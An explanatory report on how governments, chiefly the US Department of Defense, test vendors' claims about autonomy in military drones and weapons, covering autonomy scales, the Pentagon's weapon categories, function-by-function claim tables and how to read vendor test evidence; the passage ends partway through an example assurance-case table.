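# Verifying contractor claims about autonomy levels in defence AI procurement

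## What contractors claim and how a defence purchase tests it

Armed forces buy drones, boats, ground vehicles and software that their makers describe as autonomous. Before soldiers depend on such a product, the government buying it has to find out what it does without a human operator, and how reliably and safely. The vendor makes a claim, officials collect evidence, and someone with the authority to decide accepts the claim, accepts a narrower version of it, or rejects the product. The United States has published more about this process than any other state, and most of the known detail comes from its procedures.

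An ordinary sales claim is that a small attack drone "finds and strikes targets autonomously". A buyer who tries to test this claim soon discovers that it contains several promises rather than one.

A claim that a drone autonomously finds and strikes targets does not make clear what the drone does without an operator. Finding a target may mean searching a valley, noticing a vehicle, telling a tank from a tractor and keeping the tank in view while the drone moves. Striking may mean choosing which of two tanks to attack, or only steering through the last few hundred metres after an operator has marked the target on a screen. Makers of either kind of drone could make the same claim in a brochure, although US policy puts the two kinds in different weapon categories.

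The claim should also hold under particular operating conditions, which cover weather, terrain, targets, jamming and communications. A drone that picks out parked trucks on a dry airfield at noon may be useless in fog, against trucks under netting, or when a jammer has cut off satellite navigation.

A success rate needs a stated denominator. Suppose a batch of drones searches an area containing 100 enemy vehicles. The drones flag 50 objects, of which 45 are enemy vehicles and five are something else, possibly including a bus. They destroy 36 of the 45. The vendor can truthfully report that 90 per cent of detections were correct (45 of 50), or that 80 per cent of attacks on real targets succeeded (36 of 45). But for a commander who wanted the area cleared, the drones destroyed only 36 per cent of the enemy vehicles (36 of 100).

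The sales sentence doesn't cover what happens when the system fails. A drone that loses sight of its target could circle, fly home, dive into a field or pick another target, and a buyer would think very differently about each. The sentence also leaves out the human's remaining work. Someone launches the drone, draws the search area on a map, perhaps approves each attack, and may also rescue the drone. An intervention is any operator action during a mission that performs, corrects or rescues a function the vendor said the system would perform alone. A spectator may be unable to tell a demonstration with four quiet interventions from one with none.

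An autonomy claim is worth testing if the vendor names the function the system performs without operator action and states the conditions and success rate.

Government buyers also write vague requirements. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. It gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who lack experience with autonomy may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which conflict because the tool is an object. If they add a list of things to avoid, the specification still allows the arm to hit anything not on the list. They may instead remove the behaviour from the specification as untestable, which gives designers little guidance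 and leaves testers with nothing to check.

### Claims about capability and claims about safety

Besides claiming that a drone can find and strike targets, vendors make safety claims, such as that it stops on command, stays inside a boundary on the map, and behaves safely when the radio link drops. Safety claims need a different standard of evidence from capability claims. A weapon that hits 19 times out of 20 may be very good, but a stop command that works only that often is not reliable enough to protect people near the launch site.

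According to the Department of Defense, proving that a system is safe is difficult because it means proving that hazards do not exist, which is far harder than proving that they do. Autonomy makes this worse because it removes the human operator, who is an independent layer of protection. Much of the responsibility for safety then passes to the people who design and test the system.

Safety and capability can also conflict. A drone that loses its radio link is safer if it breaks off and flies home, but then an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Carrying on makes it a better weapon under jamming, but nobody can call it back. A vendor may advertise both resistance to jamming and constant human control, so the buyer has to ask which behaviour the software follows, and when. By the Department of Defense's count, 58 states, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, have endorsed a 2023 political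 declaration on military AI that calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

"Automated", "autonomous" and "AI-enabled" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An automated system gives a fixed response to a fixed condition, as a thermostat does. The Department of Defense's guidance on testing autonomy excludes such simple systems, along with the automation of tasks in machines that a human operates. An autonomous system carries out a task that a person has delegated to it, without outside control. AI is one way to do the task, and machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, is one kind of AI. An autonomous system may therefore contain no machine learning, and many machine learning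 systems, such as software that sorts satellite photographs for an analyst, do not control a vehicle or weapon.

The guidebook illustrates this with a driverless ground vehicle that has ten separate tasks, including hearing sirens, avoiding obstacles, obeying traffic law and monitoring its own fuel. Machine learning might interpret the camera images while the route planner runs on hand-written rules. The vehicle may drive itself along a clear road, then pull over when it detects a construction crew and call a remote operator to steer it past. Whether the vehicle is autonomous therefore depends on the task and the situation.

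A buyer needs to know whether a test covered an AI component or the whole system. If a vendor reports that its software recognised 95 per cent of the tanks in a set of photographs, it has tested a component. The drone that carries the software may still miss a tank because the camera shook or the picture arrived late. The Department of Defense compares AI components to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test on their own and then again as part of the whole aircraft.

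### From market research to the field

A purchase usually begins with market research. Officials in the programme office, which manages the purchase, read brochures, send vendors questions and attend demonstrations. Nearly all the evidence at this stage comes from the vendors, and the office relies on it to decide whether anything on offer deserves a contract.

The next step is often a prototype contract. The vendor builds or adapts a few units and tries them out, and the programme office uses the results to decide whether to go on. The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a group of independent advisers to the Pentagon, lists questions for judging whether a prototype demonstration shows that a technology is ready. They cover things a polished video doesn't show, including how the test environment differed from the operational one, who performed the tests,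 how the results compared with expectations, and what problems came up.

Developmental testing takes place during design and integration, to find faults and check the product against its specification. Contractors and government testers share the work. Engineers use the results to fix the design, and officials use them when deciding whether to start production. Only the government does operational testing, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic conditions, to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". Each military service has an operational test agency, and a Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees their work. The government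 also runs live-fire tests, which show how well a system survives attack or how lethal it is.

The Defense Science Board matches developmental testing to verification, which checks that a product meets its written requirements, and operational testing to validation, which checks that it does what its users need. A product can pass the first and fail the second without anyone having lied. Suppose the specification requires a drone to recognise a tank at 800 metres in clear weather, and it does so in repeated tests. In the operational test, infantry soldiers launch it from a wood in drizzle, misread the display and send it to the wrong field. Years may also pass between the day officials fix the requirements and the final operational test, and the enemy may have changed so much by then that a drone that fully meets its specification is poorly suited to the threat.

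The costliest weapons programmes, those that need more than $525 million for research, development and testing or more than $3.065 billion for procurement (in 2020 dollars), go through three formal decisions. At Milestone A, a programme presents its test strategy and starts to mature the technology. Milestone B starts full engineering development, during which the government and contractor do much of the developmental testing and operational testers make their first assessments. Those results inform Milestone C, the decision to produce. Ordinary users then carry out initial operational testing on production or near-production units, and senior officials rely on the results when they approve full-rate production and fielding. Some autonomous weapons need additional approval from top officials. Commanders and operators, who come last in this sequence, have to rely on evidence gathered by others.

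This order suits hardware better than software, which a vendor may update every week. The Department of Defense wants testing to run continuously instead, from early research until after delivery, with developers and testers sharing data. But GAO found that the Pentagon's rules for its major programmes and its main faster acquisition route largely failed to reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles.

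That faster route is the middle tier of acquisition, which allows rapid prototyping and rapid fielding and skips some of the traditional steps. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, while middle-tier efforts should finish within five. The Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion in 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programmes. Five years leaves little time to develop new technology, yet 18 of the 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and GAO found that some programmes ended without anything fit to field. DOT&E staff have also told GAO they are concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational testing. That would be a serious loss for checking autonomy claims, because the operational test may be the first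 time ordinary users try the product under realistic conditions.

The Pentagon also buys through competitions. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported in September that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second such contest. A fly-off lets officials compare products side by side, which they cannot do from sales literature. The results hold for that contest's course, weather and rules, so a buyer who expects to fight elsewhere still has to ask how far they apply there.

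### Why the buyer knows less, and may not want to know more

The vendor wrote the software, chose its training data and saw its early failures, while government testers work in a different organisation and arrive later. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in the *ITEA Journal*, treats this separation as a central difficulty of testing military AI. Companies hold the training and test data, and the government may have no right to see them. The government, in turn, has sensitive mission data that could help train the software, but security rules may forbid sharing them. Neither side knows much about how an enemy will behave, because enemies hide their plans and plant false clues.

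In its guidebook, the Department of Defense tells testers to expect that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share them. Vendors may also label and organise data in their own ways if the contract sets no standard. Testers need the data because reading a machine-learning component's code does not reveal which patterns it has learned. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle whose vision software seems to recognise stop signs but actually reacts to a certain shade of red. Every demonstration with a stop sign would succeed, and the fault would appear only when the vehicle encountered something else of that colour. A tester who could study the training images might suspect the problem, but one with only the finished vehicle would have to find it by chance. The vendor may not know about the fault either, and so may make a false claim without intending to deceive.

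Demonstrations add to the vendor's advantage over the buyer when the vendor picks the site, time and targets and can rehearse. Even formal contractor and developmental tests often take place in controlled settings, without the confusion of real operations. Later tests are more realistic, but test articles, money and time are limited, so officials may have to judge how a system will perform on thousands of missions from a handful of flights.

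A seller benefits from a generous reading of its own claim because the order comes before any failures do. The buyer can have a similar interest. GAO has found that weapon programmes regularly start from unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. When the tests uncover faults, costs rise, delivery slips and the weapon loses some of its planned capabilities. A programme manager who has promised a date and a budget therefore has reason to hope that the vendor is right, and to blame the tester for the delay. GAO's auditors think this blame is misplaced, and liken testing to the "canary in the coal mine". The pressure on testers has still grown. In November 2025 the US Secretary of Defense ordered a faster acquisition system, and his instructions included reducing test oversight.

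Fielding a system quickly is sometimes justified. The Department of Defense poses the case of a system in high demand for a coming combat operation. Nobody has tested it in some of the conditions it will meet there, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but sending it at once might save lives. The department doesn't say whether to send it. Officials in that position might reasonably field the system on limited evidence, provided they know how limited it is and tell the operators which conditions are untested.

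## Turning an autonomy level into a claim that can be tested

Vendors often shorten an autonomy claim to a grade, such as "level 4 autonomy", on a scale that ranks systems by how much they do without a human. Engineers and government offices have drawn up several such scales since the 1970s, and they don't all measure the same thing. A level 4 system only makes a suggestion on one scale, but on another it drives a car with nobody at the wheel.

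### What each scale measures

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the oldest of these scales in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It describes how a person and a computer can share a decision. In the version later researchers usually reproduce, the human does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7 and reports only if asked at level 8. At level 9 it decides whether to report, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

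The ten levels measure who has authority over a decision and how much the human is told about it, not how skilled the system is. A pressure-activated landmine would rank near the top because it detonates without human approval.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. An air defence system might track aircraft and rank threats by itself, leave the decision to fire entirely to an officer, and then guide the missile without help. Its automation is high at three stages and almost absent at decision selection, so an average of the four would describe it badly.

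In 2002, a team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory worked on how to measure autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory's autonomous control levels for uncrewed aircraft run from 0, for a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, for full autonomy. Near the bottom, an aircraft flies a preplanned mission or switches between plans. At level 4, it adapts to faults and events and replans its own route. Levels 5 and 6 require several aircraft to coordinate and then to cooperate, and higher levels require a growing understanding of the whole battle. The scale measures capability and weights teamwork heavily, so an aircraft that works alone is unlikely to pass level 4 however well it performs.

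In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began hosting a working group that produced the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework, or ALFUS. It has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. A robot that crosses a forest unaided scores the same for human independence as one that crosses an empty car park unaided, but higher for environmental complexity. ALFUS thus requires the grader to rate the difficulty of the job and the surroundings, which the older scales don't. Combining the three scores into a single level hides these differences, because a robot that does an easy job alone can then receive the same grade as one that does a hard job with help.

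The best-known scale is for road vehicles, and a vendor who advertises "level 4" has probably borrowed the phrase from it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At levels 1 and 2, software helps with steering, speed or both while a human driver keeps watching the road. At level 3, the software does all the driving but may call on a person to take over. A level 4 system also brings the car to a safe state by itself when something goes wrong. A level 5 system can do all this wherever and whenever a human could drive.

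Below level 5, an autonomy level means little without the operational design domain, which is J3016's term for the conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace in dry weather and a taxi that serves a whole city at night can both be level 4. Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the feature to do, not on test measurements, so a level 4 car can still drive badly.

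### The Pentagon's three weapon categories

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by what the operator does, so none of these grades determines how US policy treats a weapon.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by its operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still perform functions such as finding and identifying possible targets, prioritising selected targets, timing the shot and steering into the target by itself. "Fire and forget" missiles are also semi-autonomous if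 their users rely on tactics to keep everything except the chosen targets out of the seeker's view when it switches on.

Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. A drone is semi-autonomous if its operator sends it after the tank column now crossing a certain bridge, but autonomous if it is set to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, even though its hardware and software may be identical in both cases.

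The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than on how advanced the technology is. Old and simple weapons can therefore count as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A new missile with far better software does not meet it if a person picks the target. British military doctrine in 2017, by contrast, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which would clearly exclude the Harpy.

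The Pentagon's definitions also mix what a weapon can do with what its users intend. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. Some products fit both descriptions. Just Security discusses the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort, which is semi-autonomous use. A buyer who asked Anduril only for the drone's category could therefore get either answer.

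The directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, whatever their degree of autonomy
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by wire or laser
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The exclusion of unarmed platforms matters most for procurement. An uncrewed boat that patrols for a month, or a reconnaissance drone that finds targets for artillery, fits none of the three categories, even though a false identification by the drone could lead to a strike on the wrong people. A vendor may be correct that such a product falls outside the directive, but that does not show the product is safe. The Department of Defense recommends in its testing guidebook that the directive's testing principles be applied to all autonomous systems.

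### The 2026 argument over the definitions

In June 2026, Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security, the White House memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Congress took up the subject too, as the Arms Control Association reported in July in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

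The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had already clashed in February over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the break happened partly because Anthropic's chief executive meant something different by "fully autonomous weapons" than the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems". Horowitz and Kahn think autonomy is a matter of degree that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use the weapon, and that it is a mistake to want a yes or no answer based on some obvious technical feature.

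The Just Security article defends the existing categories but asks for changes, above all to "specific target group". In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still engaging a group that a person selected. The article also questions whether definitions built around the weapon will keep working when AI programs plan operations and propose targets, since much of the autonomy is then outside the weapon. Horowitz and Kahn classify software that recommends targets to a commander as decision support, which belongs to an earlier stage of an operation, and not as a weapon system.

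There is a good argument for changing little. The Department of Defense points out that the directive dates from 2012 and needed only minor changes in 2023, despite a decade of rapid progress in AI. It credits this to using a decision, selecting and engaging a target, as the threshold. A threshold based on computing power or another technical measure would have gone out of date, and companies would have designed products to stay just below it.

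The scattered tanks are the most useful part of this dispute for someone testing a vendor's claim. However the Pentagon settles the wording, the buyer can ask the vendor what the drones do when a group of targets breaks up, then break up a group of target vehicles and see whether the drones do it.

### The case against levels

The strongest official criticism of autonomy levels came from the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). After reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels, a Board task force found the levels unhelpful for design and even counterproductive, and recommended that the department abandon them.

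Part of its reasoning is that a machine usually runs several functions at once, and an operator may control some closely while leaving others to the computer. The system is then at more than one level at the same time. A patrol drone may hold its altitude without help, suggest a search pattern for approval and leave every identification to a person. If someone calls this drone "level 3", a reader can't tell whether they picked one function or averaged all of them.

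The division of tasks between human and machine also shifts between phases of a mission, as the surroundings grow more complicated or the time to respond shrinks. Autonomy levels obscure this because they suggest that designers can build a class of vehicles to run at one level throughout. In 2012 most of the effort was going into the routine middle of a mission, such as navigation along a planned route, and less into take-off, landing and changes of plan. A product can therefore earn a high grade for two hours of routine flight and still need a pilot for the ten minutes in which most accidents would happen.

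The Defense Science Board also objected that levels direct attention to the machine and away from the people who work with it. It said that using levels as a development plan had led to designs that supplied particular functions but coped poorly with surprises. More generally, it found that automation added without thought for the whole system had raised staffing and training costs and created new ways to fail, and it linked some of these failures to friendly-fire deaths.

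The task force proposed replacing levels with a three-part examination of each design. Designers would set out which tasks belong to the computer, the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander. They would then show how this division changes between phases of the mission and state the trade-offs they had made, such as accepting brittleness in unfamiliar situations in exchange for precise results in those they understood. The proposal had some following inside the Pentagon. Three years later, Bornstein (2015) presented it to an industry conference in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*.

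Other critics object to the simpler labels. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, the researcher Heather Roff argues that talking about keeping a human "in the loop" may hinder clear thinking about what is wrong with autonomous systems. A tester can learn very little from the phrase, because it covers both an operator who studies a target for five minutes and one who presses "approve" forty times an hour.

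The Pentagon never abandoned levels. Its 2025 testing guidebook describes three: a human in the loop, who must approve each recommendation; a human on the loop, who watches and steps in when necessary; and a human out of the loop. But the Pentagon adds that one system may work at all three at different times, and it tells testers to check the transitions between them, including cases where the system relies on a human to step in and nobody does. Most of the 2012 objection doesn't apply when a level is assigned to a task at a particular moment, but it still applies to a brochure that gives a whole drone a single number.

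### What levels are still good for

The 2012 critique was mainly about design. A scale that misleads engineers about how to divide work between people and computers might still help an official reading 30 bids, or a lawyer deciding which weapons need extra scrutiny.

A shared autonomy scale helps officials screen bids. If a request for proposals names the scale and the function ("J3016 level 4 for driving on unpaved roads"), vendors know what the buyer wants, and officials can quickly reject every vehicle that needs a driver on standby. The scale can't rank the remaining bids, because two trucks may both qualify even if one gets stuck every 20 kilometres and the other every 2,000. Manufacturers also assign J3016 levels to their own products, so even the initial screening relies on vendors' claims until someone tests them.

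The case for discrete levels is stronger in law, because a rule has to apply to some things and not to others, and calling autonomy a spectrum doesn't tell an official where to draw the line. California's rules for testing self-driving cars use J3016 levels 3 to 5 to define which vehicles they cover. The Pentagon's categories help determine which weapons need approval from top officials, and a Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed uses two risk levels. Every such threshold gives companies a reason to build or describe products so that they fall on the side that suits them. On this point the Department of Defense cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A threshold that depends on who selects a weapon's target is harder to game than a numerical score, though the Altius example shows that a company can still describe one drone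 in two ways.

An official can therefore use a level to decide which rules apply or which bids to read, but can't test it as a claim, because it includes no conditions, success rate or description of failure.

### One munition, three grades

In an invented example, a vendor advertises "level 4 autonomy" for a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The operator draws a search area on a map and launches the munition. It flies there by itself, changes its route if a fault or a jammer interferes, and searches for tracked armoured vehicles with an infrared camera. When it finds one, it marks the vehicle on the operator's screen. The operator then has 20 seconds to reject the target, and if the operator does nothing, the munition attacks.

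| Scale | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | 6 | It attacks unless a human vetoes the attack in time |
| Air Force autonomous control levels (0 to 10) | 4 | It replans its route after a fault but does not coordinate with other aircraft |
| SAE J3016 (0 to 5), by analogy | 4 | Within its stated conditions it flies and handles flight failures with nobody ready to take over |

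The two 4s match only by coincidence, since one is below the middle of its scale and the other is one step from the top. Neither concerns the attack. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the vendor's "level 4" would be false, because it would describe a munition that points out a vehicle and then waits for a human to do the rest. Even the 6 applies only to the attack decision. The munition changes its route and reports the change afterwards, which is level 7.

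Now suppose the vendor changes one setting, so that the munition attacks only if the operator presses "approve". Its grade on Sheridan and Verplank's scale drops from 6 to 5. The Air Force and SAE grades stay at 4, so the brochure is still accurate. But under US policy, the weapon changes from operator-supervised autonomous to semi-autonomous, because a person now selects each target. If the vendor ships both settings for use in combat, the Department of Defense treats the weapon as autonomous.

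The change also matters on the battlefield. If an operator is wounded, distracted or looking at another screen and does nothing for 20 seconds, the munition attacks under the first setting but not under the second. A trial in which an alert operator watches every target would show hardly any difference between the two settings.

### Replacing the grade with a claim table

The vendor and the buyer can replace "level 4 autonomy" with a table that has one row per function.

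| Function | Operating conditions | Permitted operator actions | Success rate | Behaviour on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly to the search area and stay inside it | Up to 15 km away; wind up to 12 m/s; satellite navigation jammed | Draw the area; launch | At least 95% of launches | Makes the warhead safe and ditches at a preset point |
| Find and mark a tracked armoured vehicle | Day or night, no fog; open ground or hedgerows; vehicle at least half visible | None | At least 85% of searches in which such a vehicle is present, within 20 minutes | Searches until the battery reaches its reserve, then ditches as above |
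| Mark nothing else | As above, with civilian trucks, tractors and buses in the area | None | At least 99% of searches | Attacks the wrong object unless the operator rejects it |
| Hit the marked vehicle | As above; vehicle moving at up to 40 km/h; radio link working until the dive | Reject the target within 20 seconds | At least 90% of attacks that the operator allows | Cancels if the link drops during the 20 seconds; climbs and searches again if it loses sight of the vehicle |
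| Stop on command | Radio link working | Send the stop command | At least 99.9% of commands, within one second | Alerts the operator and keeps trying to break off |

A tester can build a trial from any of these rows, and the vendor's system can fail it. The table also shows facts that the grade doesn't. The munition resists jamming of satellite navigation, but it can't attack if a jammer cuts the radio link during the veto period, so a vendor who advertised "full performance under jamming" would be wrong. The third row shows that if the software mistakes a bus for a tank, only the operator's veto protects the bus.

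The rates also multiply, because the second counts only launches that reach the area and the fourth counts only attacks that go ahead. If each rate is exactly at its minimum, an armoured vehicle is present and the operator never rejects a correct target, the chance that a launch ends in a hit is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 73 per cent.

The column for operator actions defines what counts as an intervention. The operator of this munition may reject a target, but having to steer the munition around a hill is an intervention. The Department of Defense directive supports this distinction by requiring weapon interfaces to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the directive also requires it to end the engagement or get further input from the operator.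 A tester cannot check this if the last column is blank.

The buyer and vendor also need to agree on what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense's definition includes faults in the machine and losses of function caused by human error, confusing controls, broken communications, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. A vendor who accepts this definition must count a miss even if a decoy caused it. If the munition can't cope with decoys, the vendor must say so in the claim's operating conditions, where the buyer will see it before signing.

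### Writing rows that a tester can use

A table like this can contain contradictory requirements, as with the robot arm whose specification required it both to touch nothing and to grasp a tool. To avoid this, the Department of Defense advises buyers to involve people who know how to test autonomous behaviour while the requirements are still being written. Buyers should specify what the system must achieve, and specify the method only if it matters in itself. People tend to assume that a machine should do a job the way they do it. An air force might require the munition to search in parallel strips because its pilots do, even though another pattern would find vehicles sooner. The table therefore sets a time limit for the search and leaves the pattern to the designers.

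The advice is also to ask for the minimum capability that the mission needs, use measurable goals where possible, state which decisions the system will make, and check the requirements against each other. In this example, the check would catch the conflict between asking for attacks after the radio link has failed and asking for a veto over every attack.

The writers also have to state assumptions that a soldier would not need to be told. Plans for using a weapon traditionally leave many of these out because human operators fill gaps in their orders with common sense. An infantryman knows to treat a tank with a white flag on its turret differently from the one beside it. Software will treat the two alike unless its designers have provided for the difference. Because a behaviour that is right in one situation may be wrong in another, each row has to name the situation along with the action.

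This takes more work at the start and requires specialists whom many programme offices lack. Some reasonable goals, such as "behaves predictably for the soldiers nearby", are also hard to quantify. For that one, a buyer may have to settle for asking soldiers to predict what the munition will do and counting how often they are right. No table can cover every situation, because nobody knows in advance everything a system will meet, so the Department of Defense advises leaving room to revise requirements when testers find a failure nobody expected.

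It also warns that narrowing the operating conditions to make a requirement accurate may leave the requirement inadequate. A vendor whose software has only worked in clear weather has an obvious reason to exclude fog, because doing so makes its claim both true and easy to test. The buyer should base the conditions on the mission before looking at what the vendor has achieved. An army that expects to fight in autumn on the North European Plain should include fog in the table and let the vendor decline that condition.

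## Vendor evidence and contract terms before government testing

A vendor that fills in a claim table for its loitering munition must also give the buyer reason to believe the figures. Before a government trial, the vendor can offer videos, test reports, simulations, accuracy scores and praise from soldiers who have used the product. A programme office can learn a lot from this material if it asks the right questions, and it can require the vendor by contract to provide what is missing.

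### Reading the company's evidence

A demonstration video can show that a system did something once, but not how often it succeeds. A drone that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and the vendor needs to show only one success. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself through Californian streets and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Tesla's director of Autopilot software testified in 2022 that engineers had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. A military buyer should ask how many attempts the vendor made and request uncut footage of all of them.

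A video can't show whether somebody off camera is steering the drone. The buyer should ask who could send commands to the drone and what they sent, and compare the answer with the radio log for the same minutes. At a live demonstration, visitors can ask the vendor to switch off the control link after launch. If the drone is a munition whose operator needs the link to veto an attack, the visitors should record every command instead.

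Company test reports are better evidence because they state a number of attempts, but the vendor decides which attempts to count. Suppose a company launches 60 munitions. It leaves out 12 flights that it ended early "for safety reasons" and eight that it blames on faulty batteries, then reports 38 successes in 40 flights, or 95 per cent. Only 63 per cent of all launches succeeded. It is fair to exclude a flight that was ended early because a fishing boat entered the range, but not one that was ended because the munition was heading for the control van. The buyer should ask for a list of every launch between the first and last dates in the report, with the reason for each exclusion and the software version on board. The version matters because, if the company fixed a fault partway through the tests, the earlier and later flights tested different products.

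A company can simulate thousands of missions, including ones that are too rare or dangerous to fly. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and the engineers who built the drone often build the simulator too. If they never thought about low sun on a wet road, they will have left it out of both, and the drone will pass every simulated mission without being tested on it. The buyer can ask which real flights the simulator predicted correctly before they took place, since it is much easier to adjust a simulator to match past flights than to predict new ones.

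Accuracy scores on the company's own data are useful mainly when they are low, because a component that fails on familiar pictures will probably fail on new ones. High scores are harder to interpret. If a company films 40 vehicles at one range over three days, cuts the film into 20,000 pictures and sets aside 2,000 at random for testing, nearly every test picture will have an almost identical one in the training data, taken a fraction of a second earlier. Software that has only memorised those vehicles will then score very well. The buyer should ask whether any vehicle, place or day appears in both the training and test data. For the Department of Defense's own operational tests of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires independent test data that developers never see.

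The mix of objects in the test also affects the score. Software might recognise 95 per cent of tanks and mistake 2 per cent of other objects for tanks. If the test contains as many tanks as other objects, 98 per cent of its detections will be correct. In a valley with ten tanks and 1,000 other objects, the same software would flag nine or ten tanks and about 20 other objects, so about a third of its detections would be correct. A buyer can work this out if the vendor reports the two error rates separately, but not from a single accuracy figure.

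The company may also have scored a different model from the one in the drone. Models trained on the same data can perform differently because training is partly random. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* lists random starting values and the random order of training examples among the causes. Engineers can therefore train ten models and report the best result. They may then compress that model to fit a small onboard computer, which can change how it performs. The buyer should ask for the score of the exact version that the company will deliver, measured on the hardware the drone will carry.

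Soldiers who have used a product in combat can judge whether it copes with mud, jamming and tired operators, but they are less able to count its failures. A crew that loses contact with a munition behind a ridge may never learn whether it hit its target, hit something else or ran out of battery. Some crews switch off the autonomous function and fly by hand, so their success doesn't show that the autonomy works. A unit that depends on the vendor for scarce drones also has a reason to judge them favourably. Combat experience goes out of date as the enemy changes its jammers and the company changes its software. The buyer should talk to units that the vendor did not choose, and ask how often they used the autonomous function, in which version, and why they stopped using it when they did.

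### From a claim to an assurance case

Someone still has to explain why this evidence, taken together, supports the claim. An assurance case does this with a written, structured argument.

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to build assurance cases for Pentagon AI. Most of them work in the Pentagon's AI office, but their framework is not binding. Every case starts from the same top-level claim: within its defined scope, the system will achieve what its users intend without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service.

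The developers first describe the mission and the system, including foreseeable misuse. They break the top-level claim into smaller claims, and settle what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will accept or reject it. They should do this before the results come in, because otherwise a company can decide that whatever it measured was enough. The developers then run tests, fix faults, check the fixes and add the results to the case, repeating this until the reviewers accept it. After delivery, they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals and after major changes.

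Suppose the vendor of the loitering munition promises that "the drone aborts if it loses its target". Nobody can test this until the vendor says what counts as losing a target and how quickly the munition reacts. A better version is "If the munition loses sight of the marked vehicle during its dive, it starts to climb within one second, in at least 99.9 per cent of cases." The vendor could support this claim by splitting it into three smaller ones. The evidence here is invented.

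| Smaller claim | Vendor's evidence | Known gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software notices within half a second that it has lost the vehicle | 200 laboratory runs in which engineers blacked out the camera; it noticed every time | No runs with smoke, glare or hedges |
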